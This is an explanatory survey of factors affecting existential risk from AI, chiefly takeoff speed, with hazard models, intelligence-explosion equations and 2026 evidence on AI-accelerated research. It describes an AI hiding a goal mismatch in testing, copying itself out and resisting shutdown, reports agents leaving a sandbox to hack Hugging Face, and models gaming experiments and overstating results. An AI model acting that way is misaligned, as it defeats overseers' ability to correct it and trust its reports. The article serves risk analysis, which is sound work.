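# Factors that raise or lower existential risk from AI: takeoff speed, oracle designs, competition, open or closed release, and consolidation

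## What counts as an existential catastrophe and as a risk factor

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI leads to human extinction or to equally permanent damage to humanity's future. Researchers disagree by orders of magnitude about how likely this is, partly because they disagree about how fast AI will develop and who will control it.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. The concept comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or would permanently and drastically destroy that life's potential. To explain why permanence matters, Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from Derek Parfit that compares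 peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people see a larger gap between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the gap between the two wars was far larger, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and only extinction would deprive humanity of all that time.

Severe harm alone does not make a catastrophe existential. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish between extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, which could happen while people stay alive and even prosperous. They add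 that, because people live scattered across the planet in very different circumstances and some would adapt, an argument that AI would cause extinction must explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail.

It can be unclear whether an event meets the definition. A world dictatorship might look permanent but fall after forty years, and people living under it could not be sure whether it would last. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, addresses this by using expected value. In one version, an event counts if it lowers the expected value of the future by more than some large fraction of the loss from immediate, painless extinction. Greaves suggests 90 percent for the fraction but finds 50 percent reasonable too. This benchmark fails for anyone who thinks early extinction would not be very bad, as some views in population ethics imply. A definition based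 on humanity's ability to shape its future depends less on such valuations, and it is also narrower than Bostrom's. If humanity freely chose to stop at today's technology, Bostrom would count that as "permanent stagnation", though humanity would still be shaping its own future.

### Five routes to catastrophe

Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and humans can no longer correct or stop them. Suppose a company puts an AI system in charge of its research, and the system has learned a goal slightly different from the one the company intended. Computing power, money and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. A capable enough system might therefore hide the mismatch during testing, copy itself to outside servers and resist shutdown until nobody could stop it.

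The experimental evidence for this is suggestive but weak. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of the properties such a scenario requires, including strategic deception and self-copying. Its overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. Most of the tests took place in artificial settings, and none gave strong grounds for predicting behaviour in real use. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the verdict is already old. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing in an isolated environment had reached the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and that it had realised this only afterwards. The incident matches only an early step of the scenario.

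In deliberate misuse, the AI obeys a user who wants to cause mass death. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with a poisonous chemical, killing 13 people and injuring 5,800, hoping to bring about the end of the world. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) ask what such a group could do with an AI system that could guide it in making a pathogen deadlier and more contagious than any natural one. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and expect AI assistants to raise that number by orders of magnitude. Killing a large share of humanity this way would still fall short of extinction, for the reasons Sienicki and Sienicki give.

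A small group could also use AI to seize power. Coups normally depend on soldiers and officials, who might refuse to take part. *AI-enabled coups*, a study by the research group Forethought, describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle: an AI workforce could be loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a few people could have exclusive access to the capabilities a coup needs. For example, a president might replace officers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only the president, and then cancel elections. This would be an existential catastrophe only if the regime could never fall. Automated surveillance and enforcement make that more conceivable than it was for past dictatorships, which had to rely on people.

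AI could worsen the existing danger of war between states. For example, two nuclear powers might back opposite sides in a regional war while relying on AI systems that cut the time for decisions from hours to minutes. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, model this kind of escalation as a product of four terms: how often smaller wars occur, how often great powers join them on opposing sides, how often that creates pressure to escalate, and how often de-escalation fails. No proxy war became a great-power war during the Cold War, which they attribute to good management of a continuously high risk. That management depended partly on having hours to decide. They think AI may raise the last three terms, though they judge only the direction of each change, not its size. War could also contribute to loss of control by pressing armies to deploy systems they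 cannot fully control, but Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang call that link the most speculative of those they examined.

Humans could gradually lose influence without an attack or a coup. Companies could replace staff and then managers with AI because their competitors do, while ministries hand over budgets and then policing. Each step might look sensible, but decades later ordinary people's votes and purchases would no longer change anything, and no institution would remain through which they could take the decisions back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that incremental progress in AI could lead to this outcome without any single leap in capability. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, since enough disruption alone would end human control. Some researchers therefore use the term "passive loss of control", but the mechanism differs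 from that of a system resisting correction.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual accounts for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while human influence declines. This assumption is open to doubt, because institutions too weak to serve people might also be too weak to keep the chip factories running. Delegating to AI systems is not by itself an existential catastrophe, because people lose at most some convenience as long as they can replace the systems and revise the arrangement.

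### Why an argument must name its route

Loss of control may not account for most of the existential risk from AI, though how much each route contributes is guesswork. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 entry to a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy, combined crowd forecasts with its authors' guesses. Assuming that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as humans across most intellectual tasks) arrives by 2070, it put the chance of existential catastrophe at 5.7 percent from loss of control and 6.0 percent from everything else. By the same figures, about 63 percent of loss-of-control catastrophes would be unrecoverable, against about 36 percent of the others. These are point estimates with no error ranges, so the closeness of the two totals means little. They do illustrate how loss of control could cause fewer catastrophes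 than the other routes combined and still account for about half of the unrecoverable ones.

The routes matter because a single change can make one of them safer and another more dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates four possible futures on four core risks. One of these risks is lock-in, in which harmful conditions, such as a global authoritarian regime, become permanent.

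| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internationally enforced halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light government regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Moving AI development from lightly regulated companies into a US national project lowers the rated risk of misuse from high to low, because fewer people can get at dangerous systems. It raises the rated risks of war and lock-in from mid to high and leaves that of loss of control unchanged. Whether the move makes the world safer overall depends on how much weight each risk deserves, which the ratings don't specify, and they leave out gradual loss of influence. The ratings are also the judgements of two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, who favour a halt and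 consider the other three scenarios reckless.

### Risk factors, and two ways to read them

A risk factor is a feature of the world that changes the probability of catastrophe without being a catastrophe itself. The philosopher Toby Ord borrowed the idea from public health, where researchers count deaths from cancer or heart disease but also ask how much ill health would disappear if nobody smoked. Ord's example is war between great powers, which can be both a route to catastrophe and a risk factor. He has suggested that eliminating it for this century might remove as much as a tenth of all existential risk. The reference entry *Existential risk factor* uses the term only for things that raise the probability and calls those that lower it "security factors". The neutral sense, which covers both, is more practical where people disagree about whether something raises or lowers the risk.

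Others make the same distinction in different terms. Grey and Segerie list competitive pressure, accidents, indifference and coordination failures as "risk amplifiers", separate from the risks they amplify. Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) had earlier distinguished the deployment of a dangerous system from "hazardous social conditions" such as unsafe development races.

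The claim that a factor raises risk can refer to two different quantities. The conditional probability P(C | F) is how likely catastrophe (C) is in possible worlds where the factor (F) is present. The interventional probability P(C | do(F)) is how likely catastrophe would be if someone brought F about and intervened on nothing else. The causal effect of F is the difference between P(C | do(F)) and P(C | do(not F)).

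Greaves uses an example to distinguish events that harm the future from events that only reveal the harm. A dictatorship has taken over the world and AI has secretly made it permanent, but most people still hope to overthrow it. When they discover the truth, the future looks far worse than it did the day before, but the discovery did no harm because the damage was done at the takeover. The same confusion can arise with risk factors. In the contest entry, the estimated probability of a fast takeoff is 50 percent under intense competition and 30 percent under mild competition. News of a fast takeoff would therefore also be evidence of intense competition, and some of the danger associated with the takeoff would come from the competition. A forecaster who learns of a fast takeoff needs the probability of catastrophe conditional on that news, while someone deciding whether to slow AI down needs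 to know how much takeoff speed itself changes the risk.

### Hazard

Factors can also change when the danger occurs and how long it lasts. The hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Let h(t) be the hazard at time t, and S(t) the probability that humanity has come through safely up to then. Over a short interval dt, S shrinks by the fraction h(t)dt, so dS/dt = −h(t)S. Solving this gives S = exp(−H), where H, the cumulative hazard, is the hazard added up over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe within the period is what remains:

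P = 1 − exp(−H)

If the hazard is 1 percent a month for a year, then H = 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and P = 1 − exp(−0.12) ≈ 0.113, or about 11 percent. Adding up the monthly risks would give 12 percent, which is slightly too high because it counts the risk in later months even if the catastrophe has already happened. Over ten years at the same hazard, H is 1.2 and P is about 70 percent.

Small yearly risks also add up. At 0.1 percent a year, the cumulative probability P reaches 99 percent after about 4,600 years. According to *what is existential security*, Ord therefore holds that lasting safety requires a yearly risk that keeps falling or stays extremely low.

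A factor can change H by changing the level of the hazard or how long people face it. A hazard of two percent a month for six months gives the same H as one percent a month for twelve, so a development that doubles the hazard and halves its duration leaves P unchanged. The source of the hazard also matters, because the danger from having a model of a given capability in the world (state hazard) is separate from the danger of moving to a more capable one (step hazard).

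### The five factors and the industry in late 2026

Five factors recur in arguments about AI and existential risk. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly matching skilled humans to far surpassing them. The choice between oracles and agents is whether the most capable systems only answer questions or also choose and carry out actions in pursuit of a goal. Competition matters because it can lead developers to race, working faster or doing less safety work than they would if rivals had to keep to the same pace. Openness is whether developers publish a model's trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Consolidation is how far control of the most capable AI, or of the computing power behind it, passes to fewer organisations.

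At the end of 2026, a few US companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest public models. The best open-weight models, whose parameters are published, are Chinese and some months behind. The leading labs also have stronger models that they have not released. Axios reported in November that the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests.

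## How takeoff speed is defined and how fast AI is now advancing

Researchers measure takeoff speed in at least four ways, and the same events can count as fast on one measure and slow on another.

### Four measures of speed

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines takeoff speed by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes, hours or days. Both points are hard to date. Current models beat most people at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy, so observers could disagree for years about whether human-level AI has arrived.

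In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining takeoff speed by economic growth, which avoids having to judge intelligence. In a slow takeoff, world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If the one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast. At growth of 3 percent a year, output takes about 23 years to double, so even a slow takeoff would be unprecedented in economic history.

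Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, measures takeoff speed by how many years of progress in physical technology the world makes per calendar year. A year of progress means the average annual progress over roughly the last twenty years in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. For example, if AI takes over all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields in 2028, and the fields then advance as far in one year as they used to in ten, the speed is ten. Cotra suspects that many people who do not worry about existential risk expect human-level AI soon but think this speed will stay low.

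The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, measures takeoff speed by the time between AI reaching two levels of capability. The first is the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as the level at which the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. This measure suits people who can see inside a frontier lab, because the outside world might look much the same throughout.

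Suppose, for example, that a lab automates coding in January 2028 and has AI that beats top experts at virtually everything by August. Seven months is very fast by the AI Futures Project's standard, but only "moderate" by Bostrom's. If batteries and materials kept improving at their usual pace, the speed would be about one on Cotra's measure. If factory construction, safety trials and permits limited growth so that output took four years to double, and only later doubled in one, Christiano's measure would class the takeoff as slow.

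The speed of takeoff is separate from when it starts. *AI 2027* depicted a takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on quantitative metrics had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, takeoff would start later and last longer, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. But a takeoff that starts later might instead be faster, because labs would have built up more computing power by then.

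Speed also differs from smoothness. A capability that doubles every month follows a smooth curve and is still extremely fast, while one breakthrough could lift AI overnight and leave years of slow progress behind it. Outsiders can struggle to tell a jump from a steady acceleration. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives an example: judging by public models alone, one could see a single step up with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Once Anthropic's internal models are included, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds that reading untenable. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.)

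### The feedback loop and the parameter r

Most arguments for a fast takeoff depend on AI improving AI. A frontier lab trains a model that can do some of its researchers' work and runs many copies of it. The copies look for algorithms that get the same performance out of less computing power. The lab's existing chips can then run more copies, which find the next improvements sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

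Diminishing returns work against the loop, because researchers find the easy improvements first. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a study for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) compare the two forces with a parameter r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do.

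Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. Each doubling of software efficiency then doubles the AI labour available for the next one. If r is 2, the next doubling takes 1.41 times as much effort as the last (the square root of 2), so with twice the labour it takes about 0.71 times as long (1.41/2). If r is 0.5, the next doubling takes four times the effort, so it takes twice as long even with twice the labour. The following table assumes that the first doubling takes twelve months.

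| r | Second doubling (months) | Third | Fifth | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 | 6 | 3 | 34 |
| 1.2 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 48 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 14.3 | 17 | 24 | 87 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 48 | 192 | 372 |

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the growth equation behind such models. Let A be software efficiency, C the computing power that the lab devotes to research, and L the research labour:

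dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β, which is above zero, for ideas getting harder to find. If AI does all the work, then L = CA. Substituting this and dividing by A gives a growth rate of δ C^λ A^(λ−β), which rises as A rises only if λ is larger than β. Eth and Davidson's r is the ratio λ/β, so the condition is the same as r > 1. (The table sets λ to 1. Ord uses the letter r for something else, the exponent 1 + λ − β, which crosses 1 at the same point.)

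Taken literally, the equation implies that when r is 2, each doubling is enough shorter than the last that infinitely many fit into 41 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen, since growth would reach some limit first, but the equation might still describe a large stretch of growth before that limit.

Ord also shows that growth can outpace every exponential without reaching infinity in finite time, as in the equation dA/dt = A log A. The time it takes to go around the loop once, which Ord calls the generation time, matters more in practice. If designing, training and deploying a successor takes three months, a lab gets four rounds a year, however large the gain from each. Growth can approach infinity only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, so Ord expects any period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when labs can no longer shorten the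 cycle. The model may also underestimate growth, because it includes only how much work AI does per chip, and a lab could also use its AI researchers to make the next models more intelligent.

Researchers disagree about the value of r. Eth and Davidson think the historical evidence suggests that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill, of the research group Epoch AI, reply that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and call for experiments. Small errors in r matter because the threshold is 1. In the table, the process slows down when r is 0.8 and speeds up when it is 1.2.

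### What could hold the loop back

Research needs computing power to run experiments, as well as labour. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much AI would have to speed up a lab's researchers to double the lab's overall rate of progress.

AI capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. If the two contribute equally and only algorithmic progress speeds up, it must become three times as fast for overall progress to double. If algorithms contribute twice as much as compute, it must become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress grows only with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's very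 uncertain estimate to about ten times as productive.

Making researchers ten times faster would thus only double progress. The same model sets λ to 1/2, which halves r, so a field that would have r = 2 if only labour mattered would be at the threshold of r = 1.

Algorithms that let experiments use less computing power would loosen this constraint, but small experiments don't always show what will happen at full scale, and thinking faster doesn't shorten a two-month training run. If computing power remains the limit, AI may have to automate chip production as well. In Cotra's "slow" takeoff, for example, the feedback loop has to include factories and equipment, so physical technology visibly speeds up before AI can fully automate science. Even then, the world would become unrecognisable within years.

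Another possible bottleneck is work that nobody can score quickly. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has worked best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A good choice of research direction is much harder to reward because its value may take a year to emerge. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

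### How much AI speeds up AI research today

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. The tasks mostly involve software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and METR's original plot showed it doubling every four months, or growing eightfold each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) extended the measurements to much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

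This trend is hard to convert into a date for takeoff. Lifland and colleagues point out that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In METR's update, models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

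The most direct evidence about the feedback loop comes from METR staff who worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, METR put the acceleration at 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures.

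METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

Readers cannot check the central conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. The public is left with a benchmark index, and high benchmark scores do not necessarily mean good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models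 on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, including the two models that top its index.

Anthropic's own figures point in the same direction as METR's but are weaker evidence. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Staff informally report that internal models speed them up about twelvefold, close to the tenfold Cotra calculated, but such self-reports are unreliable. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, found that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and its framing.

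Under Anthropic's safety policy, progress counts as "dramatically accelerated" if capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company told investors that it might reach this threshold imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

An experiment by Epoch AI, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), gives a less dramatic picture. The group asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a technique for the later stages of training, and gave each 3,000 hours of GPU time. It compared their results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

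On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and adjusting for this reduces the figure to 15 percent. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and overstated the results in their write-ups. Newer models that apparently remembered the human method still failed to match it. Owen and Bye infer that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. They add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

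These findings are compatible with METR's. Epoch AI tested whether public models can complete a research project alone, whereas METR studied a company where people use stronger, unreleased models. AI could double a lab's progress by doing most of the coding and running most of the experiments while humans choose the questions and catch false results. For the loop to run without people, AI would also have to choose the questions and catch the false results.

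### Forecasts for 2027

METR's assessment led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speedup by November at less than 4 percent.

They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with this technology would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028. If both forecasts came true, the last stretch of takeoff would take months.

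Several methods support the 2027 date. Extending the recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to pick promising experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending the speed-up that staff report gives mid-2028. The group's full model, adjusted to match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because all four methods draw on data from one company and two depend directly on METR's estimate or on self-reports.

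The group's measurements do not all agree. By July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo had revised their figure for progress on quantitative metrics to about 75 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, but in November the acceleration due to AI appeared to be five months ahead of the scenario. AI may have started to speed up research earlier than the scenario assumed, even though most capabilities arrived later. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the direction of the update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

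### Doubts about a fast takeoff

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) that predictions of an intelligence explosion rest on growth assumptions with too little support. In many fields, ideas become harder to find as research proceeds, and a process that depends on several inputs can only go as fast as the scarcest one allows. In terms of the model above, Thorstad questions the grounds for expecting r to stay above 1 through many doublings. A year of faster progress at one company is only a partial answer to his objection because, by Cotra's reasoning, AI must speed up researchers by more and more just to keep progress at its new rate.

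Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, has long argued that research labour and computing power complement each other, so adding much more labour achieves little without more computing power. This is a tighter limit than in Cotra's simple model, where extra labour always helps to some degree.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI research may be automated but denies that superintelligence would quickly follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An AI that improved itself against benchmarks inside a lab would get better at benchmarks without those gains carrying over to the outside world. To become much better at medicine or business, it would need data from real use, which accumulates slowly.

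The models that sought lucky scores in Epoch AI's experiment behaved much as Reed would predict. But Reed's argument applies less well to AI research, where a lab soon finds out whether a new algorithm reduces the cost of training. The argument gives more reason to doubt the last step, from superhuman AI researchers to AI that dominates experts in every field.

The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* objects that tests of AI research cover mostly narrow tasks with checkable answers. Agents make progress on those tasks, but the essay concludes from two case studies that they cannot yet do open-ended research.

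Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also see a growing gap between AI's performance on checkable work and on open-ended work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and take the automation of AI research seriously. They expect the speed of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. This prediction mainly concerns measures such as Christiano's and Cotra's. A lab could still take only months to go from automated coding to AI that outperforms every expert, even if hospitals, courts and factories took years to use it.

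## Whether a faster takeoff makes catastrophe more likely

The usual argument that a fast takeoff is dangerous has four premises. Safety research takes calendar time, and a fast takeoff leaves less of it. Failures of weaker AI systems can reveal the dangers of stronger ones, but this helps only if people have time to act. Laws, agencies and companies adapt slowly. And when AI improves quickly, a developer a few months ahead could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on everyone else. Each premise gives some reason to fear speed even without the others, so the argument could still hold if one or two were false.

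### How well the premises hold up

The benefit of extra time for safety research depends on which models researchers can study. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) likens slowing down to study those models to researching human psychology with experiments on bacteria. Current models do show failures such as deception, so he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

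AI might also do safety research during a fast takeoff. In *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect time late in a takeoff to be much more valuable than time early on, because smarter AI can help with alignment and governance. This help would fully make up for the shorter time only if AI sped up safety research as much as everything else. It probably won't, because safety research needs a lot of judgement, which is where models still do worst. A misaligned AI put to work on its successor might also align the successor to itself.

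The premise about warnings has had one real test, the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. The warning had some effect, but Anthropic didn't announce until the end of November that it would delay one training run by about six weeks. A four-month response might be quick enough today, but it would be too slow in the scenario that the economist Li Gan uses to study takeoff. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calculates that takeoff in this scenario lasts 18 months and that AI makes the second half of its progress in the last three. The summary of a *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic* describes the same danger, that software progress might become ten times faster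 just as extremely dangerous capabilities appear.

Few people dispute that institutions are slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares politics to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If institutions are slow enough, a modest change in takeoff speed makes little difference to them. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks AI is already too fast for them, and a legislature that cannot respond within 18 months may not manage it within 30. Extra months would most help those who already have the power to act, such as a security team or a regulator with a law to enforce.

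The premise about leads is the weakest. By Gan's equations, a rival six months behind would have covered only 29 percent of the distance when the leader finished. Stretching the same takeoff to 36 months would raise that to 40 percent, so slowing down narrows the gap without closing it. The leader also has to keep its lead in capability long enough to turn it into power. Lifland and colleagues point out that US companies cannot yet keep out the spies of a determined state, so if they sprint to superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately.

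### State hazard and step hazard

The main drawback of a slower takeoff is that people spend more months exposed to each dangerous system. Gan uses a model to weigh this drawback against the benefit of more safety research. Catastrophe in the model means an irreversible loss of human control, and Gan splits the danger into state hazard and step hazard.

State hazard comes from models already in use. It builds up over time, because each month gives a model more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard comes from moving to a more capable model, whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how much capability increases, not on how long the increase takes. Gan compares the two to the danger of each day spent high on a mountain and the danger of each stretch climbed.

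Let F be capability, running from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the AI Futures Project's two milestones. Let S be the stock of safety knowledge. The hazard at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard per month and k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Safety knowledge scales both down, and knowledge gained on one model goes on protecting people from later ones. Without any safety knowledge, the cumulative hazard over the whole takeoff is

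H = ∫ h(F) × (dt/dF) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

The first integral grows with the time spent at each level of capability. The second does not contain time at all.

Suppose a takeoff lasts six months, with a state hazard of 1 percent a month and a total step hazard of 0.06. Then H is 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is about 11 percent. Doubling the length to twelve months raises H to 0.18 and the probability to about 16 percent. But if safety work done in the extra time halves both hazards, H falls to 0.09 and the probability to about 9 percent. The slower takeoff is safer if the extra work reduces the total hazard by more than one third.

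### The 75 and 40 percent example

Gan takes the model's main numbers from a worked example by Lifland and colleagues. In that example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. Under a safety-case regime, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance falls to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China.

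These figures are assumed inputs, not measurements. Lifland and colleagues offer them "for the sake of example", and Gan calls them judgements. Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), also uses 25 percent at full speed, which becomes 10 percent under the regime if the cumulative hazard falls in the same proportion.

To fit the regime into the model, Gan treats it as a twelve-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which safety research continues and computing power stays constant. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and one of 40 percent to 0.511. The pause lowers the probability from 75 to 40 percent if each month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. After twelve months, 36 percent of the later hazard remains, or 0.493, and the hazard during the pause adds 0.018, for a total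 of 0.511.

The model is therefore not evidence that a pause would work, since Gan chose the productivity of safety research to make it work, and nobody has measured that productivity. The model does show that whether a pause works depends on how productive safety research is.

### When slowing down helps and when it adds risk

For a short pause after which development resumes as before, Gan derives the value of each month of delay:

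v = m × A − w

A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, m is the rate at which a month of research reduces it, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start of takeoff in the scenario, v is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117. With A and w at those values, a month of delay would be worthwhile even if it removed only 0.2 percent of later hazard. This threshold is low because Gan assumes that the first model is almost harmless. If AI that can automate coding were already dangerous to have around, a month of delay would have to remove a much larger share of later hazard to be worthwhile.

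Late in the takeoff, by month 15.9, waiting another month adds risk instead of reducing it, because the current model is so dangerous and so little hazard is left to prevent.

If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero, and a slower takeoff only adds time exposed to the state hazard. Gan tests this case with a rule that cuts the share of computing power going to capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent. Takeoff then lasts 30 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that makes labs do their research with older models raises the probability by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes near the end of takeoff, when the state hazard is highest.

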